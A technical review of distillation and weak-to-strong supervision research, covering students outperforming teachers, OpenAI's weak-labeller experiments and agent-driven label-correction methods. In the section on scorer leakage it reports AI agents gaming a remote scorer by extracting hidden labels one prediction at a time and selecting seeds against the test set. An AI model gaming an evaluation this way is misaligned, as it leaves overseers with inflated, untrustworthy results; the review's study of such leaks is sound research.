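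### What a score from GPT-4 can show

GPT-4 was both the critic and the scorer, so this experiment could not have shown that a student surpassed its critic. An AlpacaEval win means only that GPT-4 preferred the student's answer. When GPT-4 is wrong about a question, a student that has learned the right answer loses points.

A student model could still write answers that GPT-4 ranks above its own, because GPT-4 doesn't always write the answer it would rank highest. But the researchers would have needed questions with checkable answers, or an independent judge, to learn whether the student's answers were actually better.

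GPT-4 may also have scored students trained on its answers higher partly because they sounded like GPT-4, given the bias towards similar models that Goel and colleagues found. The Claude experiments have the same weakness, since Claude scored the students that had learned from Claude. The study is therefore good evidence about AlpacaEval win rates but weaker evidence about the quality of the answers.

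### When the student already has the teacher's data

GPT-4's preferences added little for students that had already learned from its answers. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) later found a similar effect in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, with a teacher and student that had learned from the same dataset. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Tulu 3, a public set of 939,000 instructions with answers, then used it as the teacher to train students of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same data. During distillation, each student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every token, both on the dataset's answers and on answers it generated itself.

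With only 10,000 examples, distillation beat plain SFT by up to 5 points on average across five benchmarks. The advantage faded as the data grew, and with the full dataset the 8-billion-parameter student scored 51.5 after distillation and 51.6 after SFT alone. The teacher scored 66.4. Distillation had stopped helping while the student was still about 15 points below the teacher, so the teacher's level was not the limit. Switching to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a teacher with much broader training, raised the student's average by about 4 points. The researchers infer that distillation helps when the teacher knows something the student can't easily learn from the data.

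Distillation also helped when human data was scarce. On a set of school science questions, the smallest student scored 26.7% after SFT on about 1,100 human-labelled examples. It scored 70.3% after training first on 100,000 teacher-labelled examples and then distilling on the human-labelled ones. The teacher scored 91.4%.

Liu, Ma and colleagues describe the teacher's ability as an upper bound on what students can learn from its synthetic data. No student in their main results outperformed its teacher, though the largest student came close on summarising dialogues (44.3 against 45.0, measured by overlap with reference summaries). Other researchers have since trained students that outperformed their teachers, so the bound does not hold for every kind of distillation.

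### Answers checked by running code

In *ChartVerse* (2026), Liu, Lin and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter student model outperformed its 30-billion-parameter teacher, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking, at answering questions about charts. Their method gets the correct answers by running code instead of taking them from the teacher.

A short program draws each chart and contains the exact data behind it. A language model reads the program and writes a script that calculates something from the data, such as the largest gap between two bars. Running the script gives the answer, and the model then writes a question to fit. The researchers keep the question only if the model reaches the same answer when given the question and the chart's program, which guards against questions that don't match their scripts.

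The teacher then attempts each question three times from the image of the chart. The researchers keep only the questions that it gets right once or twice. They use its correct solutions to these for SFT, and reserve the hardest questions for reinforcement learning. Every solution the student imitates ends in the right answer, even though the teacher often gets these questions wrong. The code accepts almost no wrong answers, but it can't check whether the reasoning was sound.

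SFT on the teacher's attempts raised the student's average over seven chart scores from 56.9 to 62.5, just short of the teacher's 62.9. Reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts then raised it to 64.1. The student scored higher than the teacher on five of the seven scores, the same on one and lower on one.

Computing the answers accounts for only part of the improvement. The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter student model on 100,000 examples made in different ways. Its average score started at 53.9.

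| How the questions and answers were made | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| A model generated them from the chart image | 56.5 |
| A model generated them from the chart's code | 56.8 |
| A script computed the answers | 57.4 |
| A script computed the answers, with selection by difficulty | 57.8 |

Computed answers added 0.6 points to generation from code, while ordinary generated data had already added nearly 3. The comparison leaves out reinforcement learning, where reliable answers may matter more because they decide the reward. ChartVerse also used another outside model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to write the first 60,000 chart programs, and trained its chart generator on them. Claude's programs influenced which charts the student saw, but the answers still came from running code.

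### Learning from the student's own attempts

In on-policy distillation, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, the student writes the response and the teacher provides guidance along the way. The teacher can then correct wrong turns that would never appear in its own answers. If $\pi^*$ is the teacher's distribution, a common version of the method minimises

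$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi^*(y\mid x)\big].$$

The training loss is still lowest when the student copies the teacher exactly. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that students end up close to the teacher. They trained Qwen3-4B as a mathematics teacher, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then distilled this teacher back into the original model. The student's score on four competition benchmarks rose from 15.4 to 46.5, compared with the teacher's 46.0.

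To go further, Yang and colleagues changed the target. They had the student continue in the direction in which reinforcement learning had moved the teacher:

$$\log\pi_\theta = \log\pi^* + (\lambda-1)\big(\log\pi^* - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) + \text{constant}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and $\lambda=1$ gives ordinary on-policy distillation. If reinforcement learning raised the probability of a correct step from 20% to 60%, and there is only one alternative step, the student's target at $\lambda=1.25$ is about 70%. If reinforcement learning had made the teacher more likely to make a mistake, the student's target would exaggerate that too.

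At $\lambda=1.25$ the student scored 48.0 in mathematics, 2 points above its teacher. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning brought the teacher only to 46.9. At $\lambda=1.5$ training could become unstable and performance could fall. The student received no new answers during distillation, but rewards for correct answers had determined how the teacher changed, so the student benefited indirectly from those checks. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher that scored 59.7, the same student reached 45.3, so the method did not close a large gap in ability.

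### Choosing better questions

*Ask to Distill* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves the questions rather than the teacher's guidance. It trains a copy of the student to write questions on which the teacher can help. A question earns a high reward if the teacher often disagrees with the student about the next token but still gives weight to tokens that the student considers likely. Penalties discourage long responses and repetitive questions. The method uses no reference answers and does not check whether the student's responses are correct.

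After on-policy distillation on these questions, Qwen3-4B rose from 21.6% to 35.9% on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems. Its teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored 33.7%. Training on an existing bank of coding questions raised the student only to 31.0%. The student's lead over its teacher amounts to about eight of the test's 342 problems, and across six coding tests it averaged lower than the teacher, at 39.6 versus 41.8.

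The distillation used no outside information about correct answers. The student presumably led on this one test because it combined the teacher's guidance with its existing abilities, though the experiment did not isolate the cause.

Sun and colleagues got a weaker student when they used a stronger teacher. The teacher, a 30-billion-parameter model, averaged 50.0 on the coding tests, but the student reached only 35.7. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a teacher with lower benchmark scores gave better distillation, apparently because it reasoned more like the student. The paper also concludes that a teacher needs to offer knowledge the student hasn't met in training, which a higher score doesn't guarantee.

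### Passing the teacher and falling back

A student can also overtake its teacher during training and then lose part of its lead. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Beyond the Teacher* with small models that learned to carry out tasks over many steps. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text, a small Gemma model started at 16.5% success, while its 31-billion-parameter teacher scored 68.9%. The student reached 82.8% partway through on-policy distillation, then fell to 73.7% by the end.

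A simple model shows how a student can temporarily outperform its teacher. Suppose a task requires two correct decisions and the teacher makes each correctly 83% of the time. It completes $0.83\times0.83$, or about 69%, of tasks. The student starts at 99% on one decision and 10% on the other, so it completes about 10%. Distillation pulls both figures towards 83%. If the weaker decision changes much faster, the student will for a while be near 99% on one and 83% on the other, and complete about 82% of tasks. With further training, the student continues to become a better imitator, but its accuracy on the stronger decision drops to the teacher's level and its success rate falls to 69%.

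In this example, the weak decision changes 40 times as readily as the strong one. The researchers chose this ratio for illustration, but their measurements show the same pattern. At its peak, the Gemma student completed 94.5% of the tasks its teacher usually completed and 57.4% of those its teacher usually failed. The teacher completed only 4.7% of the latter. In a parallel experiment with Qwen models, the average probability of actions that had led to success but that the teacher strongly disfavoured fell from 0.36 to 0.12 within five updates after the peak.

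Stopping at the peak would preserve some of the gain, but performance peaks at different times on different kinds of task. Zhong and colleagues instead use outside information about whether each attempt succeeded. In successful attempts, they ignore the teacher on any action it rates as less likely than the student does, and they push the probability of such an action back up if it drops below 50%. With this change, the Gemma student finished at 88.9% on ALFWorld. The students finished above their teachers in all six combinations of two model families and three benchmarks, though in one case by only 0.6 points.

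The teacher still helped students that ended up outperforming it, even though they also had the success signal. Reinforcement learning from the same signal without the teacher scored 5.5 points lower on average across the three Qwen benchmarks.

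## Small models labelling data for GPT-4

The teachers in most of these experiments were at least as capable as their students. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) instead used small models to label data for much larger ones, up to GPT-4. The researchers worked at OpenAI, on a team preparing for a time when people must supervise models more capable than themselves. If such a model wrote a million lines of complicated code, for example, no person could reliably say whether the code was safe to run. Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on, so the researchers had a small model stand in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman model. Later studies of weak labellers have largely kept this method.

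### Three training runs

The method needs a task with known answers and two pretrained models of different sizes. The researchers then do three things:

1. Fine-tune the small model on correct labels for half of the training data, and have it label the other half.
2. Fine-tune the large model on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, for comparison.

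The performance gap recovered (PGR) is calculated from all three models' scores on the same test. If the labeller scores 60%, the student trained on its labels 75%, and the student trained on ground truth 90%, the weak labels have closed 15 points of a 30-point gap, which is a PGR of 0.5. Closing one point of a two-point gap would also give 0.5, so PGR is best read alongside the accuracies.

The models all came from the GPT-4 family and shared the same general design and pre-training data. The largest used about ten million times as much pre-training compute as the smallest. The paper's "GPT-2-level" labeller is a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself.

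Burns and colleagues used three kinds of task. The first drew on 22 public language datasets, covering ethics, common sense, sentiment and similar subjects. They turned each into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct, so guessing scores 50%. The labels for these questions were probabilities, such as 0.7, so the student could also learn from the labeller's uncertainty. The second task was chess puzzles, in which the model had to name the best next move. The labeller and student each trained on 50,000 puzzles. The third was reward modelling, in which the model predicted which of two replies a human rater had preferred, using the data behind ChatGPT's reward models. This task is the closest to AI preference labelling, although the researchers measured only how accurately the student predicted preferences and didn't use it to train a policy.

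### Good results on language tasks, poor ones on preferences

Students outperformed their labellers in nearly every pairing, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR with weak labels alone | Effect of a larger student on PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak labellers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest labellers, sometimes above 40% when student and labeller were close in size | Fell |
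| ChatGPT preferences | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change |

In the paper's headline result for language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. With the smallest labeller, the median was about 25%.

A PGR of 10% on preferences is a small gain. If a student trained on ground truth scored ten points above the labeller, a student trained on the labeller's weak labels would score only one point above it. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They could not explain why the results were so much worse on preferences than on the language tasks, and listed this as a question for future work.

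In chess, a student model could have a positive PGR even when fine-tuning had made it worse. GPT-4's pre-training data included chess games, so the models could already solve some puzzles without fine-tuning. Some students that learned from much weaker labellers ended up worse than the same model without fine-tuning, and still beat their labellers only because they had started so far ahead.

### The student begins to copy mistakes

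The argument for the labeller ceiling depends on unlimited labels. Burns and colleagues used limited data and few passes over it, and they could see the student begin to copy the labeller's mistakes. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than the labeller, its accuracy on true preferences rose at first, then began to fall well before the student had seen all the data once. Since each example was new, the student was learning the pattern in the labeller's mistakes rather than memorising examples.

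Stopping each run at its best moment, judged by the correct answers, would have raised PGR by about 5 points on preferences and 15 points on the language tasks. A developer with only weak labels can't do this. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels gave a PGR about 10 points lower than stopping by the correct answers.

Larger students copied fewer of the labeller's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when data is limited. This is encouraging for the use of weak labellers, but the result covers only the mistakes that small language models make, and other mistakes may be easier to learn.

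### Letting the student disagree

The most successful remedy on the language tasks was the auxiliary confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own answers. Suppose the labeller gives a probability $f_w(x)$ that the answer to question $x$ is yes. The student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1, is $\hat f(x)$. The student then trains towards a mixture of the two:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x).$$

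If the labeller assigns "45 days" a probability of 0.3 and the student assigns it 0.8, plain training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With $\alpha=0.75$, the student's 0.8 rounds to 1 and the target becomes $0.25\times0.3+0.75\times1=0.825$, so the student's probability rises slightly instead.

The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, so the student can start learning the task from the labels before its own predictions count for much. The cutoff for rounding also moves so that exactly half the answers in each batch become 1. This relies on the fact that half the correct answers are yes, and it makes the method hard to use outside classification tasks with only a few possible answers.

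With the smallest labeller and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student performed almost as well as the one trained on ground truth. It also copied fewer of the labeller's mistakes, which was the purpose of the loss.

Smaller students did slightly worse with the method than with plain training. It could also do harm when labeller and student were close in size, or on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. If the student in the example had given a wrong answer 80% probability, the loss would have reinforced that mistake in the same way, so the method helps only when the student is usually right where it disagrees with the labeller.

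### Smaller steps and more familiar data

Bootstrapping goes from the labeller to the final student in several small steps instead of one large one. The labeller labels data for a slightly larger model, which labels new data for a larger one, and so on up to the final student. In chess, Burns and colleagues put two intermediate models between the labeller and the student and used new puzzles for each step.

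A made-up example shows why this can help. Suppose the labeller solves 20% of puzzles, and three successively larger models would solve 40%, 60% and 80% if they trained on correct solutions. If a direct jump to the largest model recovers only 5% of the gap, that model solves 23%. If each small step recovers 40% of its own gap, the three models solve 28%, about 41% and about 56%, so the largest recovers about 60% of the whole gap.

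Bootstrapping improved PGR on chess, especially for the larger students. It helped only a little in early tests on the language tasks and not at all on preferences. Chess was the only setting where PGR fell as the gap between the models widened, so shorter steps had an obvious advantage only there.

For preferences, the researchers tried generative fine-tuning. They removed the human verdicts from the ChatGPT comparison data and trained the student to predict the text of all the replies, including those that raters had ranked worst. They then trained it on the weak preference labels. The idea is that a model just trained on many such replies will represent the differences between them more clearly, and will need less information from the labels to identify the difference that matters.

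This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, even though the student trained on ground truth received the same extra step. Stopping training at the ideal point would have brought total PGR to 30–40%, but finding that point again requires correct answers. People or stronger models had also written some of the replies, so the student may have learned things about good answers that a weak labeller could not have supplied.

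None of the three methods worked in every setting, and many other methods hardly worked in any. Stronger regularisation and rephrased questions brought no real improvement. Keeping only the labels that the labeller was most confident about helped when label accuracy was very poor, at around 60%, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70 or 80%.

### Do weak labels teach or elicit?

Burns and colleagues attribute their results to weak labels eliciting knowledge the student already has. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also be able to judge whether a piece of code does what the user asked. Similarly, a labeller that ignores leap years can't teach a student about 29 February, but its labels may still be good enough to show that the task is to check the count of days. A student that has already learned the calendar can then check the count correctly.

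Two of their experiments support this account. On seven language tasks, the largest models became competitive with fine-tuned ones when the prompt included just five correctly labelled examples, which is enough to show a model what the task is but hardly enough to teach it a skill.

In the other experiment, the researchers used correct labels to fit a simple linear classifier to the student model's final activations. The classifier averaged 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% when the model had first been fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. After the weak-label fine-tuning, the classifier was also noticeably more accurate than the student's answers. Weak labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations, even where its output was still wrong.

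If the student's knowledge comes from pre-training, a student with too little pre-training should fail to beat its labeller. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using 154 saved versions of the open model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, taken at different points in pre-training. Models of about a billion parameters labelled the students' training data, which was human preference data on helpfulness and AI-generated data on harmlessness. The early versions, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, failed to beat their labellers. Later versions beat them, and accuracy then levelled off.

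This result fits the elicitation claim, but the design made it likely. Yao and colleagues froze each student and trained only a linear layer on top of it, so training on the labels could not have given the student new internal features. The experiment shows that pre-training must supply the necessary features when fine-tuning can't, but it does not measure how much a student might learn from full fine-tuning on weak labels.

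Goel and colleagues showed that labels can also pass on some knowledge. They estimate that a student with everything its labeller knew, plus everything that correct labels could draw out of the student, would score 89.2%. The student trained on ground truth scored 86.3%, so it is not a true upper limit, though it is still a useful comparison, and a PGR above 1 is possible in principle.

Elicitation can also fail. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models' labels. The student may have lacked the skill, or the labels may have failed to bring it out. The evidence from chess is clearer, because Burns and colleagues also trained students on correct solutions to easy puzzles. These students improved on average, but on hard puzzles, rated above 2000, they did no better than the same models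 without fine-tuning.

### Where the analogy with people may break down

Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiments may make weak supervision look better than it will be with superhuman models. First, superhuman models may imitate human errors much more easily than GPT-4 imitates a small model's errors. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are probably good at predicting what a person would say, including the mistakes. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting a small model's mistakes.

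The researchers tested an extreme version of this worry by including the labeller's answer in every question, so the student could match the labels by repeating what it had read. This made copying easier without changing the student's knowledge or the labels' accuracy. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

A milder test kept the labeller's error rate fixed and changed which questions it got wrong. Student models recovered well from random mistakes and poorly from mistakes they could easily predict, in line with the theory of inherited error. Human mistakes probably include both kinds, but the experiment can't show in what proportion.

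The other difference is that GPT-4's pre-training data very probably contained science questions much like those in the tests, with answers written by people. If so, the weak labels only had to bring out human-level work that was already in that data. There would be no such examples of superhuman work, so superhuman knowledge might be harder to elicit.

To check this, the researchers had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label photographs for DINO, a model that had learned from images without category labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%, the student trained on its labels scored 64.2%, and the student trained on ground truth scored 74.9%, which gives a PGR of 41.5%. The effect therefore does not require the student to have seen the answers in pre-training. But people can easily name the object in a photograph, so the test does not show whether weak labels can elicit knowledge that no person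 has.

### Replications on newer models

OpenAI released code for the experiments and announced a $10 million grants programme for more work on the problem. Others have since confirmed the basic effect on open models, but the gains from the confidence loss have been much less dependable.

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, trained Llama 3 8B on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B. The student beat its labeller on all 21 datasets where the models had room to differ. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21, but the average improvement was small enough that it could be chance ($p=0.135$). Two other changes to the loss were no more convincing. Retraining a fresh student on the first student's answers brought no consistent gain, and removing labels that looked wrong based on the student's activations generally made results worse. EleutherAI notes that OpenAI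 had also seen little benefit from the confidence loss with models in this size range, so these results don't contradict the GPT-4 result.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used OpenAI's code with a larger student, Qwen-14B, and two labellers, the real GPT-2 and the stronger Qwen-1.8B. The table gives the PGR for each labeller.

| Dataset | GPT-2 labels | GPT-2 labels, confidence loss | Qwen-1.8B labels | Qwen-1.8B labels, confidence loss |
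|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 46% | 61% | 45% | 59% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 4% | −11% | 18% | 33% |
| CosmosQA (reading and common sense) | 21% | 27% | 21% | 21% |

On BoolQ, the effect of the confidence loss depended on the labels. With GPT-2's labels, it lowered the student's accuracy to 62.2%, below the labeller's 64.9%, although the student reached 89.9% when trained on ground truth. With better labels, it nearly doubled the performance gap recovered (PGR). A developer without correct answers would have had trouble telling whether the confidence loss was helping or hurting.

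In all these experiments, the labeller had trained on the same kind of data it later labelled. People supervising an advanced model may have to judge unfamiliar material, as a radiologist does with scans from a new type of machine. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They corrupted photographs in 19 ways, so that the images differed from those the labeller had trained on. The student did worse than its labeller on 11 of the 19 corruptions.

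Jeon and colleagues had more success using several labellers at once and having the student learn during training how much weight to give each. On unfamiliar images, this method beat every other one they tried, including the confidence loss and bootstrapping. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate labeller, without any information about which one that was.

EleutherAI's negative results lead it to the stronger conclusion that plain training on weak labels may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, the rest of the gap would be things that only correct labels could teach. A few failed methods are limited evidence for that, and later work at Anthropic counts against it. In Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers*, two researchers using earlier methods recovered 23% of the gap on a pair of Qwen models, and AI agents given the same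 problem did better.

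## Repairing weak labels with the student's own knowledge

The confidence loss gives the student's own answer the same weight on every question, however reliable the label is. A finer method would estimate how likely each label is to be wrong and correct it accordingly. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026) that AI agents had found several methods that work roughly this way.

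### Nine agents working on one problem

The labeller was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a chat model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model without post-training. Both had to pick the better of two chat replies. The training pairs came from two public preference datasets. Half of the testing used new pairs from the same datasets. The other half used two different benchmarks, to check whether a method also worked on less familiar data.

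Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including training on all the weak labels and training only on the most confident ones. Their best result was a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and could read the others' findings and code.

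Each agent also began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and, according to Anthropic, reached only about three times the human result. The comparison between people and agents was uneven because the people spent a week adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

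The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces. To test a method, an agent sent its predictions to a remote scorer, which held the correct labels and returned a PGR.

### Correcting a label with Bayes' rule

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, replaces each weak label with a probability that takes the student's opinion into account:

1. Ask the untrained student which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies. Its answers give a starting probability and show how stable its opinion is.
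2. Estimate how reliable the labeller is on each pair, based on features such as the labeller's confidence and whether the student agrees with it.
3. Combine the student's probability with the label by Bayes' rule.
4. Train the student on the combined probabilities. Then use the trained student's predictions to repeat the estimates and the training, for two rounds in all.

Suppose the student gives reply A a probability of 0.8 of being better, and a labeller that is right 70% of the time chooses B. If A really is better, the labeller had a 30% chance of choosing B by mistake. If B is better, it had a 70% chance of choosing B. The corrected probability of A is

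$$\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.7}=\frac{0.24}{0.38}\approx0.63.$$

The student therefore trains towards a mild preference for A, although the label was B. If the labeller were right 90% of the time, the probability of A would fall to 0.31 and the student would train towards B instead. If the labeller guessed at random, the student's probability for A would stay at 0.8.

The method has no correct labels from which to measure the 70%, so it chooses the error rates that make the labeller's actual choices most probable, given the student's predictions. Roughly speaking, if the student is almost certain about 1,000 pairs and the labeller agrees on 700 of them, the labeller appears to be right about 70% of the time. This works only if the student's certainty is justified, because where the student is confidently wrong, the method counts the labeller's correct choices as errors.

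Bayes' rule in this form also assumes that the two models make errors independently. If neither model accounts for leap years, the student may give a wrong date a probability of 0.8, and the labeller may choose the same date. The calculation counts the labeller's choice as independent evidence and raises the wrong date's probability to 0.90. Since language models share many errors, some corrected labels will be wrong with higher confidence than before.

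### Looking for an answer that stays consistent

Another of the agents' methods reached 0.93 by looking inside the student. It uses a consistency probe, a simple linear classifier that reads a model's internal activations and that developers can train without any labels. The technique is called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a statement and its opposite cannot both be true. If $p^+$ is the probe's probability that "A is better" is true and $p^-$ its probability that "B is better" is true, training minimises

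$$\big(p^+-(1-p^-)\big)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalises contradictions, such as giving both statements a probability of 0.9. The second penalises indecision, because a probe that gave both statements 0.5 would incur no penalty from the first. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 make both terms small.

The loss is the same if the probe swaps true and false throughout, so a trained probe may separate better replies from worse ones without showing which group is better. The agents' method chooses the direction that agrees with most of the weak labels, which can work well even if many of those labels are wrong.

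The method then resamples the training pairs. It favours pairs where the probe and the labeller agree and at least one is confident, and rarely picks pairs where they disagree. After one pass of ordinary training on this sample, the method stops using labels. It tries small random changes to the student's parameters and shifts the parameters towards those that make the student's answers more confident, and more consistent when the order of the replies is swapped.

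For example, a student that gives the reply shown first 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other scores 0.8 on that pair. If it gives the reply shown first 0.9 in both orders, it is reacting to position and scores only 0.16. The final prediction combines 16 students trained from different random seeds.

However, a student that always preferred the longer reply would also get a perfect consistency score. The method depends on quality being easier to find in the student's activations than length or some other feature, and on the weak labels pointing towards quality.

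### Mixed results on new tasks

Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied two of the agents' ideas to checking mathematical solutions and computer code. They could adjust the settings for the new data but not change the methods. The best idea from the chat task reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in code, which was still double the human baseline for code. The other idea reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in code. It relied heavily on the untrained student's own predictions, which were much weaker for code.

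The researchers also tried the posterior-label method on Claude Sonnet 4, using production data about which chat replies were more helpful. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. The full study identifies this method as the one that scored 0.78 on the small models, although Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe the trial as a test of the agents' best method. The result therefore doesn't apply to the method that scored 0.97.

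According to the researchers, the base model's preferences between the two replies were too weak to correct the labels. For example, if the student gives A a probability of only 0.52 and a labeller with 70% accuracy chooses B, Bayes' rule gives B a corrected probability of 0.68, barely different from the labeller's 0.70. The researchers suspect that they did not draw out all of the model's knowledge, because they asked it only for a single-token choice between A and B, without letting it reason first.

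### How much ground truth came in through the scorer

The training data behind the 0.97 result contained no correct labels, but correct labels still influenced the choice of method because the agents could query the scorer as often as they liked. The researchers acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set".

Some agents exploited this. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Agents also extracted individual labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. On mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the labeller. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it found cheating. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds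 of hours.

Choosing the best-scoring method can also inflate its score, even when no one cheats. Suppose 100 methods are equally good, and each picks the better reply 75% of the time. On a test of 2,000 pairs, chance moves each measured accuracy by about one percentage point. If the gap between the labeller and the ground-truth student is ten points, one point equals 0.1 of PGR. The best score among 100 independent methods would then be about 0.24 too high. Similar methods tested on the same pairs would vary less. With these invented figures, one round of selection would not raise a PGR of 0.23 to 0.97, though repeated rounds could add more.

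Selection also brings in ground truth when the winning method really is better, because a developer with only weak labels would not know to choose it. Picking one of 1,024 methods conveys at most 10 bits, no more than ten yes-or-no labels, but even a few bits can matter a lot. Suppose a consistency probe separates good replies from bad ones with 80% accuracy, but the developer doesn't know which group is the good one. One trusted bit that identifies the good group determines whether the developer's labels are right 80% of the time or 20%.

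The 0.97 therefore comes from weakly supervised training and fully supervised method selection. The tests on mathematics and code are better evidence that the methods work, because the agents had developed the methods on other data. But if the researchers tuned the settings for these tests against correct labels, the results still relied partly on ground truth. Both ideas looked good on chat, but one was harmful on code, and a developer without correct labels for code could have picked it.

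Chen, Wen and Kirchner's August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, controls this leak more tightly. Agents tried to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy in small models. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, never saw the test examples, and did not know that a further benchmark existed. For each of the ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark. The researchers still warn that a best score out of roughly 150 methods is "biased upwards". When they used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, they tested the winner on another evaluation.

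Telling an agent about a hidden test may not be enough to change its behaviour. A commenter on *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* told Claude that its true goal was to do well on a hidden test set, but Claude still spent its last 13 submissions trying different random seeds on one algorithm.

### Learning which labels to trust

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) openly uses correct labels, but takes them from a different dataset. Its method tries to find the weak labels that are already right and trains the student only on those, without changing any of them.

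A trust function is a small neural network that estimates whether the labeller's answer is correct. Its input is the labeller's internal state, taken from the last layer at the last token of the answer. The researchers train it on the labeller's answers to questions with known answers, each marked right or wrong. They then use it to score the labeller's answers to new questions without known answers, keep the highest-scoring labels, and fine-tune the student on them.

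For multiple-choice questions, the researchers trained the trust function on about 100,000 labelled questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and applied it to five other question sets. For mathematics, they trained it on one set of problems and used it to select answers to another. For chess, they trained it on some puzzles and used it to select labels for others of the same kind. The table gives the accuracy of several students, in per cent. The three training sets in each row were the same size.

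| Task | Labeller → student | Labeller | Untrained student | Unfiltered weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3 1.7B → 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 3 1B → Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
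| Chess puzzles | OLMo 2 1B → 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

The filter helped most clearly with Gemma and Llama, where unfiltered labels made the student worse and trusted labels brought it close to the level reached with correct labels. On general knowledge, the filter added only about a point. Unfiltered labels gave a PGR of 0.97 there, but the untrained student would already have had a PGR of 0.78. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure gains from the untrained student's score, and by that measure unfiltered labels recovered 87% of the possible gain and trusted labels 101%.

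The Qwen chess student did better with trusted weak labels than with correct ones, mainly because the two sets contained different puzzles. When the researchers kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the labeller's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6, almost the same as before. The trust function tended to choose easier puzzles, but this does not explain the gain for the largest student, which scored only 35.9 with randomly chosen puzzles of the same spread of difficulty.

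The method needs a fair number of trusted labels. On chess, the trust function gave a correct answer a higher score than a wrong one 76% of the time after training on 100 labelled examples, 84% after 1,000 and 96% after 50,000. Guessing would give 50%. The labelled examples also have to come from a similar kind of task. A trust function trained on chess did so only 56% of the time on multiple-choice questions.

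The researchers also used ground truth, though less of it, to set the size of the training set. For general knowledge, they counted how many of the labeller's answers were correct and kept that many examples, up to 2,000. They did this to compare selection methods fairly. A developer without correct labels could not do the same, so the researchers suggest setting the cut-off with a small labelled sample from the new task. In one test, a cut-off meant to keep the error rate below 10% retained 16% of the weak labels.

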